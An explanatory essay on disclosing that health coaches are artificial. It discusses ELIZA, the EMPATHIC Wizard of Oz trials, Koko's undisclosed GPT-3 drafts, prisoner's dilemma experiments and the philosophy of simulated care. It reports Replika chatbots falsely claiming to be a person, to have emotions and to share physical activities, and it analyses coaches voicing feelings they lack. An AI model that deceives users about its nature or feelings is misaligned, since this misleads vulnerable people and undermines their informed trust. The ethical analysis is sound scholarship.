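# Should users be told that their health coach is artificial? Disclosure, perceived empathy and simulated care

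## What is a virtual health coach, and how does it simulate empathy?

A virtual health coach is a program that converses with a person, by text, voice or animated figure, to help them reach a health goal such as walking more, eating better, taking medicine on time or coping with low mood. A medication reminder, by contrast, issues the same prompt whatever state the user is in. *The EMPATHIC Project* (Brinkschulte, Mariacher and colleagues, 2021) describes a coach that follows the user's progress and fits its encouragement to their circumstances. The paper also holds that advice delivered with empathy helps to build trust in a way that bare facts do not. Many developers therefore write sympathy, pleasure and worry into their coaches. This is simulated care, meaning words and behaviour that express concern from a system that presumably feels none. Much of it is directed at older people living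 at home, which raises the question of disclosure, or whether someone must tell users that the coach is a machine, and how telling them affects their comfort, their trust and how much they walk.

Perceived empathy is how far a user feels understood and cared for, whatever the other party feels. It is distinct from her belief about whether a person or a machine is answering. A user can know that her coach is a program and still feel heard by it. She can also believe that she is talking to a machine when a person is typing the replies. The history of coaching programs has examples of both.

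### ELIZA and the relational agents

The first example was a program that answered typed English sentences, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described in *ELIZA* (1966). Its best-known script made it respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's own words back to her. The program looked for a keyword in the sentence, tried to match the sentence to a template attached to that keyword, and inserted part of what the user had typed into a stock reply. Given "I am very unhappy these days", it could match just the words "I am" and put the rest after "How long have you been", regardless of what the rest meant. In the conversation that Weizenbaum printed, the program also replied "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", although it had no representation of sorrow.

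Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview for ELIZA because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum thought this assumption maintained the patient's sense of being heard. On his account, most of the empathy that people perceived in ELIZA came from their own assumptions about it.

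In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) added the story that made the program famous. His secretary, who had long watched him work on it, asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

Writers on chatbots have relied heavily on this anecdote, but it supports less than they often claim. It shows a person confiding in a program, or preparing to, while fully aware of what it was. But her request may have had as much to do with her employer as with ELIZA, since people want privacy for a diary too. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem, pretend they were speaking to a psychiatrist and never leave the role, so he had asked for some of the involvement he saw in others. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) compares his early and later versions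 of the story. In 1967 he used it to illustrate how well the program kept up an illusion. By his 1976 book he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". "Delusional" is an odd word for a woman who, by his own account, had a feeling or a wish for privacy but no false belief about the machine.

Unlike ELIZA, Laura was designed to help users reach a goal. Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab created her as an animated exercise adviser, which people consulted daily for about a month. They called her a relational agent, meaning a program built to form a lasting social bond with its user. One version of Laura made small talk, referred back to earlier conversations and expressed sympathy, while another gave exercise advice without these touches. In results published in 2005, users of the sociable version reported a stronger bond with her but did not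 exercise significantly more than users of the other version. Such a bond is one part of what psychotherapists call the working alliance, which also includes agreement on goals and tasks.

### The EMPATHIC coach and its hidden operator

The European Union later paid for a coach of this kind for older people. CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, lists EMPATHIC as a 36-month project costing about four million euros, with trials in Spain, France and Norway. Its stated aims include "emotionally believable interactions" that would prevent loneliness and sustain health. Brinkschulte and colleagues planned for the coach to read the user's face and speech and mirror them, which would in turn promote empathy in the user, and they wanted emotional bonds to form. In *Ageing in the 21st century in Europe*, Torres, Tenorio and colleagues proposed a business plan in which public money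 would launch the coach and a percentage of the sales arising from its recommendations would then maintain it. In their example, somebody who feels "a bit blue" ends up buying a theatre ticket through the coach.

The developers based the coaching on GROW (goal, reality, options, will), a method used by human coaches. In a conversation about walking, the coach asks what the user would like to manage and why it matters to her (goal), what she does now and what gets in the way (reality), what she could try (options), and what she will do and when (will). She can return to an earlier stage at any point. The coach mostly asks questions and leaves the answers to the user. In *The EMPATHIC Project*, a mid-term report, Torres, Olaso and colleagues (2021) write that French participants often felt insufficiently coached because the figure on the screen asked for their information and gave them no advice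 in return.

Those participants were taking part in a Wizard of Oz study, an experiment in which a hidden person operates what participants believe is an autonomous machine. Engineers use the method to test a system before it exists and to collect recordings for building it. Each participant chose one of five animated figures, and the staff member left the room. An operator elsewhere watched the participant's face over a video link, followed a flow chart of the conversation, and either picked a prepared sentence or typed a new one. A speech synthesiser read it out, including any typing errors. Each person had two conversations of five to ten minutes, the first a general introduction and the second about eating habits.

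In *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach*, Palmero, deVelasco and colleagues (2023) report 157 recruits with an average age of about 72. They write that all of them were "properly informed" and signed a consent form, and that ethics or data-protection bodies in the three countries approved the protocol. They also write that the method's key principle is that participants believe the system is autonomous. The information given to participants must therefore have left out the human operator. Torres and colleagues found it useful that participants thought they were meeting a prototype, because participants then forgave the pauses while the operator typed. Neither account of the sessions says whether staff revealed the operator afterwards. The mid-term report mentions a debriefing, but the only feedback it includes from that stage is complaints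 about the questionnaires.

Brinkschulte and colleagues distinguish between an avatar, which a human controls, and an agent, which a computer program controls. The participants met an avatar and took it for an agent, the opposite of the mistake that people usually worry about with chatbots. Other researchers have used the same disguise in a trial where human coaches posed as an AI. Torres and colleagues found that the idea of a virtual agent frightened many people of this age, who needed about ten minutes to lose their fear. The developers also meant to keep an operator in the final product as a permanent backup for requests that the program could not handle, so a user could be talking to a machine at one point in a conversation and a person at another.

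The team eventually tested a coach that ran automatically. *Dialogue Management and Language Generation for a Robust Conversational Virtual Coach* (Vázquez, López Zorrilla and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 79 older people in the same three countries. They gave shorter answers than earlier participants had given the hidden operator, and they rated the coach as less human and less engaging. Spanish and French users found it slightly more enjoyable, perhaps because the operator had been slow. The comparison is rough, since the groups differed and the operators may have asked more open questions. Still, both groups thought they were talking to a machine, so the differences seem to have come at least partly from the conversation itself and are unlikely to be explained by what users believed.

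### How a coach produces an empathic turn

In an invented example, a widow has agreed with her health coach to take a daily walk. When the coach asks in the evening how it went, she answers, "I did not go for my walk. Since my husband died I don't see the point." The coach replies, "I'm so sorry. I know how that feels. I worry about you when you stay in. Shall we try ten minutes tomorrow?" To reply this way, a system has to detect a sign of distress, choose a type of response, put it into words and return to the goal.

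A coach can detect emotion from the user's words, voice or face. Palmero and colleagues trained an emotion recogniser for EMPATHIC on the recordings from the Wizard of Oz sessions, using speech, facial expression, gaze and head movement. Native speakers of each language had labelled the recordings, some from the audio alone and others from the silent video. They labelled the emotion they perceived, which may not be the emotion the person felt. The best versions reached around 68% accuracy on the audio labels and 72–74% on the video labels.

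The recogniser had no category for sadness, so it could not have labelled the widow "sad", whatever her face and voice showed. Labellers found 151 short segments of sadness in the Spanish speech, one in the French, and none in the Norwegian or the video. A model cannot learn a category from so few examples, so the team kept calm, pleased and puzzled for the voice, and neutral, happy and pensive for the face. Sadness was rare because the participants were healthy volunteers, well disposed to the experiment, and the coach was asking them about food. Older people also tend to show emotion less strongly in face and voice than younger people do, which makes it harder to recognise. A system that works from the widow's words has a much better chance of detecting her sadness, because the phrase "since my husband died" makes her loss explicit.

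The coach then selects a type of response. It could offer condolences, ask about the husband, suggest that she talk to a friend or a doctor, or go on to the next question. In the EMPATHIC coach that Vázquez and colleagues describe, one component stored the last emotion detected and used it to set the emotion in the figure's voice. A separate conversation plan, built around GROW, determined what kind of sentence came next, such as a question about the user's present situation. Going by their description, the detected emotion changed how the coach sounded but not what it asked.

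The same team worded the replies by filling gaps in prepared templates, in a style defined by health professionals. When a sentence could be worded in several ways, a small language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to estimate which words are likely to follow others) picked the most probable version. The team did not let such a model write the replies because they could not control its output well enough. Torres and colleagues had also learned from the hidden operators that stock approval such as "interesting" or "good" disturbed the conversation. Repeating a participant's own words as a question ("You walk 2 hours every day?") kept it going, as Weizenbaum had found half a century earlier.

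Later coaches use language models for more of this work. e-VITA is a joint European and Japanese coach for older people. Test users of its first dialogue system asked for more accurate answers, according to *Interaction with a Virtual Coach for Active and Healthy Ageing* (2023). The version in *Empowering Smart Aging* (2024) combined 304 scripted categories of user request with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model since superseded. It also used data from motion trackers and an emotion recogniser, and it could start a conversation itself. This change matters for simulated care because a language model can tell the widow "I worry about you when you stay in" without anyone having chosen that sentence. Its developers can discourage such sentences through training and instructions, but they do not approve each one in advance. In a coach built on templates, someone would have written the sentence and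 could remove it.

The last step, the return to the goal, is rather poor coaching in this example. The widow has just said that she no longer sees the point of walking, which is a remark about the goal, but "Shall we try ten minutes tomorrow?" belongs to the will stage. A coach that followed GROW would go back and ask what, if anything, she still wants from her walks.

### Recognising, sharing, concern and help

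Psychologists generally treat empathy as having several parts. Brinkschulte and colleagues planned to assess it with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire by the psychologist Mark Davis that separately scores tendencies such as taking another person's point of view and feeling concern for others. When judging a coach's reply, it is useful to distinguish between recognising a feeling, sharing it, being concerned about it and helping with it.

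Recognising a feeling means identifying it correctly, and an observer can check whether a program has done so. The reply to the widow shows little recognition, since the coach could also say "I'm so sorry" to someone with a sprained ankle. "It sounds as if the walks made more sense when he was alive" would show more recognition, let her correct a wrong guess, and make no claim about the coach's own feelings.

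Sharing a feeling means feeling some of it oneself. When a virtual coach tells a widowed user "I know how that feels", the sentence implies that the coach shares her feeling and has been bereaved too, which no program has. Concern means wanting things to go better for her and minding if they do not. "I worry about you when you stay in" implies a concern that continues between conversations, when the program may be doing nothing related to her. Both sentences are false if the system feels nothing, but whether they deceive a user who knows they come from a program is a separate question.

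Help is different again, because it does not depend on anybody's feelings; a bored doctor can still set a bone. The coach has helped the widow if ten minutes outdoors would do her good and its suggestion gets her out of the door, but not if she needed to talk about her husband, even if it sounded warm.

Perceived empathy is how well the widow feels the coach understands her, and it can be high or low whichever of these the coach manages. Brinkschulte and colleagues also planned to use the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, on which one party to a relationship can rate how well the other understands them. Users can rate a machine this way without researchers first settling whether it feels anything. The widow might give the coach high marks for "I know how that feels" and low marks for the more accurate sentence about the walks.

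## Why might users be owed the truth about who is coaching them?

The widow who gives high marks to "I know how that feels" may do so because she thinks a person typed it. Ethicists have several reasons for thinking that someone should correct her, though this is not obvious if the coach is helping her. Some of these reasons require only a truthful answer when she asks, while others require telling her before the first conversation.

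### Arguments for disclosure

Under the medical ethics rule of informed consent, a professional may treat someone only with her agreement, and her agreement counts only if she knew the material facts. A coach that tries to change how she eats or takes her medicine is a health intervention, so she must be told that it is a machine if that fact is material. Most of the dispute is about whether it is material. American states apply different tests of materiality, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. Some require disclosure of what a reasonable physician would disclose, others of what a reasonable patient would want to know.

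The most thorough case against a duty to disclose comes from the philosopher Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. He argues that doctors who consult machine-learning software while forming a judgement do nothing wrong by not mentioning it. Doctors also draw on lectures and past patients, and they don't owe anyone a list of these. He also argues that patients' preferences can't determine what a doctor must disclose. In a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but that would not oblige the doctor to tell them. Hatherley's thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2025), reaches the opposite conclusion about software that recommends treatments, which suggests that the question is finely balanced.

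The comparison with lectures does not transfer well to coaching. It works because a doctor weighs the software's output and answers for it, whereas a virtual coach talks to the user directly. A report to the Council of Europe, quoted in *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, makes the same distinction, saying that systems that interact with patients should identify themselves but that background use is "a more difficult question". Hatherley's example of the gay doctor is harder to dismiss. If users would turn down a machine out of mere prejudice, their refusal would not make it material that the coach is a machine. The best reply is that a doctor's sexuality has no bearing on the care, while being a machine does affect what a coach can offer. *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* (Just and Elvevåg, 2026) points out that users of a chatbot may feel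 cared for without the confidentiality rules or the duty to warn that bind a human therapist. A widow who thinks a nurse is reading her messages may expect the nurse to ring someone if she stops eating.

Another argument for disclosure holds even if the truth is of no use to the widow. It begins from respect for persons, the idea that people are entitled to run their lives by their own reasons. Someone who deliberately gives her a false belief in order to steer her takes away some of that control, even if she ends up healthier. Campos, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI as Third Agent*, relay the story of a patient who had been messaging a clinic representative called Jennifer about refills and an appointment. Jennifer was friendly and chatted about personal matters. When the patient arrived and asked to say hello, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. Nothing in the story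 suggests that the refills went wrong. Campos and colleagues ask whether discomfort in such cases comes from the deception or from having formed a relationship with something non-human. Only discomfort at the deception supports disclosure here, because someone who dislikes the company of machines would be just as uncomfortable if told at the start.

Respect for users clearly rules out a coach that claims to be human, but it is less clear whether it rules out one that never mentions being artificial. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* holds that truthfulness obliges clinicians to answer any question honestly, but notes that a patient may never think to ask whether AI is involved. A clinic that gives its program a woman's first name and lets it make small talk has also helped produce the false belief that the coach is human, so it can hardly blame the patient for not asking.

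Users also have to judge how far to trust the advice. When a person answers fluently and confidently, that is some evidence that they know the subject. A language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong about a drug interaction, so users who take it for a person will rely on the wrong clues. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* accordingly scores chatbots on whether they state at the start that they are not human and explain what they are for. But telling users that the coach is a machine improves their judgement only if they know roughly how machines fail. Hatherley cites research in which people preferred their own judgement to that of an algorithm that performed better, so a bare label could put users off good advice.

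Fairness is another reason to tell users the truth, because people decide what to confide according to who they think is listening. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* summarises studies in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of confiding and worried less about the impression they made. Other work suggests that in health care, distrust of machines may outweigh this effect. Either way, the belief affects what people confide, so deceiving them about the listener is an unfair way to obtain their confidences. Users are also owed the truth when a person is hidden behind a supposed machine. The EMPATHIC participants, whose faces a hidden operator was watching, might have told a machine something that they would have kept from a person.

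Discovering that a supposedly human coach is artificial can also hurt. In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, Yi, Wedgeworth and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten young people who had a history of suicidal thoughts, asking them about supportive messages that an AI might draft. One compared being tricked into thinking a human was there to finding a cardboard cutout where a person should have been, and asked "how much more alone can you feel". Ten interviews about a hypothetical service cannot show how common this reaction would be, but they do show that this kind of deception could make a user feel more alone.

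The last argument concerns people who may never use the coach. A patient who learns that some Jennifers are programs has reason to doubt the next Jennifer, who may be a nurse. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* warns that undisclosed AI could damage public confidence in health care. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, participants overwhelmingly expected health services to tell patients about it. Hatherley could answer that wanting to know something doesn't mean being owed it. But this argument only requires that people expect to be told, because they lose trust in a health service that disappoints them, whether or not their expectations were reasonable.

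### The transparency–efficiency trade-off

The strongest argument against a strict duty to disclose is that disclosure could harm the user it is meant to protect. If a label makes the widow feel less understood, as some experiments suggest it would, and feeling understood helps her keep walking, then the label may lead her to walk less. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of 101 articles, reports that some authors think deception makes such systems more effective.

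Hatherley also worries that hospitals and developers could use disclosure to shift blame for a badly tested system onto the patient who went ahead after reading the notice. This risk does not depend on how the label makes anyone feel, and coaching companies could certainly do the same. It seems to be a reason to demand more of them than a notice, not to let them omit it.

The phrase "transparency–efficiency tradeoff" comes from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, in which Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 online workers play at least fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. About half of the participants had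 a human partner. The others played with a bot running a learning algorithm that repaid cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished prolonged defection. Within each group, the researchers told roughly half of the players the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot, and lied to the rest. This let them separate the effect of playing with a bot from the effect of believing that the partner was a bot.

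Players cooperated slightly more with actual bots (46% of the time) than with actual people (41%). But they cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner they believed was a bot, whether or not it was one. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did by the second, and the effect persisted over fifty rounds. Bots that players believed were human got more cooperation than real people did, but they lost this advantage when players were told they were bots. The researchers also told 190 other players that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human. This made essentially no difference to how they played.

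Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues limit the result to one kind of transparency and one kind of efficiency, and coaching differs from the game. A player who defects against a cooperating partner makes money at the partner's expense, and may feel less guilty about it if they believe the partner is a bot. The widow gains nothing at her coach's expense by skipping a walk. The players also confided nothing in their partners. Some of the loss may have come from the algorithm, which lowered its expectations as people defected and then became less likely to try for mutual cooperation, a problem that a coach's designers could avoid.

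Some of this may still apply to health coaching. The paper cites earlier work in which people broke promises to a computer more easily than promises to a person, and agreeing to "ten minutes tomorrow" is a kind of promise. But the researchers also expect some things to be easier with a known bot, such as giving negative feedback, because there is no need to save face. Users may likewise find it easier to admit to a coach they know is a bot that they have stopped taking their tablets.

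### What concealment has to gain

Suppose the widow gets a benefit B from a coach she believes is a person. Disclosure reduces that benefit by d, so an honest coach gives her B − d. If the company conceals the truth, she discovers it with probability p and then loses L, so her expected benefit is B − pL. Concealment therefore gives her more expected benefit only if pL is less than d.

The following numbers are invented. Over a year, a coach that she takes for a person gets her out for 100 extra walks, and one that she knows to be a machine gets her out for 90, so d is 10. If she discovers the truth, she gives up the coach and ignores the next offer of help, which loses 60 walks in total, so L is 60. Concealment then produces more walks on average only if the chance of discovery is below 10/60, or about 17%. If the chance is 1% a month, it is about 11% over the year, and concealment averages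 93 walks against 90 for disclosure. At 2% a month, the chance over the year is about 22%, and concealment averages only 87. If her neighbours hear the story and give up another 30 walks between them, L rises to 90, and concealment does slightly worse than disclosure even at 1% a month.

So the answer can depend on small differences in quantities that are very hard to estimate. It also depends on the sign of d. If the widow is less embarrassed in front of a machine and does better when she knows she is talking to one, d is negative and concealment cannot be the better choice. The formula also has the awkward result that a company can strengthen its case for deceiving her by making the deception harder to detect. The company would also estimate p itself, and it has an interest in a low figure.

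People who think that users have a right to the truth reject the calculation itself, whatever the numbers. In the model, a deception that nobody discovers does no harm, so if p is zero, concealment wins for any positive d. A defender of the right thinks that a widow who dies believing that Jennifer was fond of her has been wronged, although she never felt it. Adding a fixed penalty w for the wrong itself, so that concealment wins only if pL + w is less than d, would not meet the objection, because a large enough d would still justify the lie, and a right is supposed to rule out that kind of exchange. A surgeon, for example, may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however much good the operation would do. The central question is whether someone can be wronged by something she never finds out, which no experiment will settle.

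In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt took an intermediate position when commenting on the 2019 experiment. He hoped for a default right to know, at least where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. A weightier consideration could override that default, but a gain of ten extra walks a year probably would not be enough.

### Could users agree in advance not to be told?

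People can usually waive their rights, but the widow would find this one difficult to waive. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues noted that a machine cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing what it is, and she cannot then forget what she has learned. They concluded that people would have to agree beforehand to a general policy of letting machines deceive them in some circumstances. They compared this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury cannot see who is playing. But the jury knows that the screen is there, and nobody tells it anything false about the violinist. The researchers also concede that blind hiring serves both fairness and efficiency, while for a bot that hides its nature, efficiency may conflict with respect and dignity.

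Individual consent is easier to defend. At sign-up, a service could explain that some of its coaches are people and some are programs, and ask whether the user agrees not to be told which. Like a patient in a placebo trial, she would know that something was being withheld, and nobody would have lied to her. But she may then suspect every coach of being a machine, which would undo much of the benefit the service hoped to gain from concealment. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* describes another proposal, by Gray, in which users can choose a "deception mode" that gives the program more human features. Users who turn this on have agreed to the deception, so it hardly wrongs them.

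Neither kind of agreement would clearly cover a coach that answers "yes" when a frightened user sincerely asks whether she is talking to a person. Agreement would also mean little from someone with dementia, and some authors in the same review consider it particularly wrong to let people with dementia mistake a machine for a person.

### Koko

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the free mental-health service Koko, announced on Twitter that it had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. On Koko, one user writes a few sentences about what is troubling her, a bot passes them on anonymously, and another user replies. Most users are adolescents, according to Koko's website as reported in New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023). For a few days in October 2022, the people replying could ask GPT-3 for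 a draft and then send, edit or discard it. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* reports that Koko offered this on 30,000 posts and that helpers accepted about half the time. In other accounts, 30,000 is the number of messages that GPT-3 helped to write.

Helpers and recipients received different information. Helpers saw the draft introduced with the words "I'm just a robot, but here's an idea of how I might respond", and Graber-Stiehl (2023) reports that they did not know GPT-3 had written it. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said that recipients saw a note that the message was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The note was true, but the bot that took down people's worries and passed them on had the same name, so a recipient could easily have thought that it had only helped in some routine way. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental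 Health Counseling* (2023) reports that Koko also promised "real people who truly get you" on the chat platform Discord.

Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people had written alone, and that response times fell by half. He then wrote that "once people learned" a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work". Many readers took this as an admission that Koko had deceived its users, and some still cite it as evidence that labeling messages as AI-assisted makes support less effective. Morris later told Gizmodo that "people" referred to himself and his team, who had come to find the messages sterile. *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns* notes that his clarifications seem to contradict the original tweet.

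If the later account is right, Koko is not evidence for the trade-off and may even be slight evidence against it, because recipients gave higher ratings to the messages that carried the note. Some recipients may not have noticed or understood the note, and the quicker replies could explain part of the difference. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* describes better evidence that such drafts can help, from a study in which nearly half of recipients preferred messages that peer supporters had written with a chatbot's help, and rated them 20 percent more empathetic.

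The critics mostly objected to the lack of consent and review. Art Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, said it was unclear what users had known, and that the test was "highly unethical" if they had not known. He wanted clear consent, independent review and a warning that the tool was experimental. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone testing technology on people in a vulnerable state should "overly disclose" what they are doing. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* repeats a false charge that Koko had replaced its peers with ChatGPT. The peers decided what to send, and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

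Morris himself provided most of the defence, arguing that the feature was opt-in, that a person checked each message, that Koko collected no names or contact details, and that a university would have classed the work as "exempt" from consent requirements. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* was more sympathetic than most commentary and encouraged experiments in health care, though only under "the highest ethical standards". In *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, the journalist Edwards withdrew a statement that research without consent is illegal in the United States, because the rule he had cited covers only federal research.

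Morris's defence is weakest where it concerns the recipients. The helpers chose to use GPT-3, and the recipients could at most decide not to read the reply. Koko does fairly well on the argument from respect, at least on outright lying, because it labelled the messages. It does worse on fairness to people who confide. A teenager who wrote down her darkest thought for "people just like you" had not agreed that a helper could run it through a language model, unless the sign-up process made this clear, as Morris said it did. She saw the note on the reply only after she had confided.

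### Deception in research

Psychologists deceive people fairly often, with official approval. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues misinformed 340 of their 698 players in a study cleared by ethics boards at MIT and the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi. It is fair to ask why a coach that helps people should be held to a stricter rule than a game with no benefit to its players.

Part of the answer lies in the conditions placed on deception in research. The American Psychological Association's code, for example, allows deception only if the study has significant value and no honest method would work, and never to hide a likely source of pain or severe distress. Researchers must also explain the deception as early as they can, usually in a debriefing at the end, and let participants withdraw their data. An ethics board with no stake in the result normally judges whether a study meets such conditions. At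 Koko, Morris decided for himself that the work would have been exempt. After the criticism, Koko announced in *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) that its clinical advisory board would discuss ethics review for future work.

Debriefing also sets p to 1 in the model, since every participant finds out, so researchers have to keep L small. In practice, that means short studies with little at stake. A company that plans to hide indefinitely that its coach is artificial has an incentive to keep p low, while L probably grows each month as the user confides in the coach and becomes fond of it. Someone who learns after fifty rounds of a game that her partner was a bot has little to be upset about. A board would have much more trouble approving a study that let the widow believe for a year that Jennifer was a person, because a debriefing could not take back what she had confided.

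## Is simulated care still deceptive when users know it comes from a machine?

Suppose the clinic tells the widow on the first day that Jennifer is a program. She will no longer mistake her coach for a nurse, but it may still tell her that it worries about her. A coach can convey that it is a person, that it feels something, and that it has a relationship with the user. Disclosure directly contradicts only the first of these, and its effect on the other two depends on what she already believes about programs. If she is sure that no program has feelings, she can infer that Jennifer isn't worried. If she thinks that newer programs probably do have feelings, she may still believe that Jennifer worries about her, even though she knows it isn't a person.

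For *Missing the human in AI* (2026), Monti, Grünloh and Worthington each used Replika, a chatbot its makers advertise as a companion "who cares", for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. One researcher's chatbot said it was a real person in the phone. When the researcher objected, it agreed that it was not human but called itself a digital being with emotions. The chatbots also promised to share activities that need a body, such as running a marathon, and one refused to call this lying.

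Most health coaches presumably make less extravagant claims, but the widow's coach also claims more than it can support. Disclosing that it is artificial does more to correct some of its statements than others.

| The coach's sentence | What it conveys | What remains once she knows it is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry." | A feeling, though people often say it as a courtesy | The courtesy, and perhaps the feeling |
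| "I know how that feels." | A feeling, and a life in which somebody died | She can infer that the coach has lost nobody, but may still think that it feels grief |
| "I worry about you when you stay in." | A feeling that lasts between conversations, and a relationship in which she matters to the coach | All of it, if she thinks that programs can worry |
| "Shall we try ten minutes tomorrow?" | A joint plan, which is a modest sort of relationship | The plan, which the coach can honour by asking about it tomorrow |

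Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions with robots in mind, often Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use to calm people with dementia. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 248 publications on such robots in the care of older people and lists deception about personal bonds that do not exist among the hazards. The review excludes virtual figures on a screen, so applying the debate to coaches requires some caution. Unlike Paro, which responds to stroking but makes no statements, a coach can make false statements about itself.

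### Does feeling cared for depend on a false belief?

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) argue in *In the hands of machines?* that simulated care is nearly always deceptive. A friend may take a person's hand or weep with her, and in their view these responses make sense only because the friend is frail and mortal too. A machine is neither, so it might imitate the responses but cannot care. Older people who feel that a robot cares for them must therefore be deluded, whether they consciously believe it or merely react as if it were true.

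Sparrow and Sparrow object to the delusion for two reasons. The first is that people have a duty to see the world as it is, though they consider this failure minor. The more serious objection is that people want others to love them, and merely believing that others do would not satisfy that wish. They cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that can give someone a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to swap their real lives for it. On this view, a robot that makes older people happy through a false belief leaves their wishes unmet, and anyone who sets out to do this is manipulating them, even if the aim is their happiness.

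Much of this argument does not apply to users who have no false beliefs about the machine. In a footnote, Sparrow and Sparrow grant that a robot might amuse such users, but they compare this to having an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for company. This is a prediction about how much good a machine that deceives no one can do. They made it when, in their judgement, no robot could simulate emotion well enough to interest a normal adult for more than a few hours. According to research that Monti and colleagues cite, Replika's users regularly become attached to it, and some chatbot users report that simulated empathy means something to them even though they know its source. Given this evidence, the footnote now looks like the weakest part of the argument.

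People also respond emotionally to things they know are unreal, a point the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh stresses in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012). He divides the charge of deception into three claims: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions are not real, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it is not. He replies to the first that current robots have no intentions and that their designers usually just want people to find them easy to deal with. He replies to the second that most people accept emotional engagement with characters in films and games, including the talking rabbits in films for young children. His later paper, *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (2017), compares such technology to stage magic, in which the performer and the audience produce the illusion together.

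A story from a Canadian care home fits this reading. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker who used to sit and watch while English-speaking residents took turns with Paro. When a researcher invited her to pet it, she hugged and kissed it, and told it about her white cat and how much she missed her family. The story does not record what she thought Paro was. But she could have done all this without believing that it cared, since people talk to photographs of the dead in much the same way.

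Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, accept the comparison with magic for audiences who know something about robots and enjoy working out the trick. They doubt that it holds for young children or for older people with cognitive limitations. The comparison also fits health coaching poorly, even for users without such limitations. Unlike a film, a coach may ask a widow about her husband and then try to change what she does the next day. It may express worry and explain her tablets in the same voice, a minute apart. If the worry is fiction and the advice about tablets is not, someone has to tell her which parts are fiction.

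Coeckelbergh's answer to the third claim is more radical. He draws on a philosophical tradition that rejects any sharp line between how things are and how they appear. A robot may appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to call either appearance the true one. This is hard to accept for a health coach, because how the coach appears to the widow does not affect whether anyone will find out that she has stopped eating. Coeckelbergh himself ends by advising designers who want people's trust to build robots that do not provoke the charge of deception, at least for now.

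### Apparent feelings and hidden purposes

Sharkey and Sharkey think that deception can occur without intent, so they reject the defence that developers never meant to fool anybody. The viceroy butterfly, for example, deceives birds without intending to, because it has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible. Some people with dementia mistake a toy doll for a real baby and give up their own beds so that it can sleep, although its makers designed it for children. On this account, a person who believes that a robot cares about her is deceived even if no one intended her to believe it. The deception is wrong when it does harm, and developers share the blame if they should have foreseen it.

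This is particularly useful for coaches that run on language models, since nobody may have chosen the sentence "I worry about you". If deception required an intention, the company could say that no one had deceived the widow, and it would escape blame too easily. Two other philosophers, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, think that deception does require an intention. They also think that deception by robots is wrong only if it manipulates people for the deceiver's own ends.

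Some deception might be acceptable even when developers foresee it. In *Robot lies in health care*, Matthias (2015) argues that a machine that says "I love you" necessarily deceives, because it has no such feeling, but he sets out four conditions under which robots may deceive patients. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) restates them: the deception must serve the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, do no harm and be transparent. A coach that says "I'm so sorry" comes fairly close to meeting the transparency condition if it has already told the widow that it is a machine. "I worry about you when you stay in" is harder to reconcile with the autonomy condition, because she might go out to spare feelings that the coach does not have.

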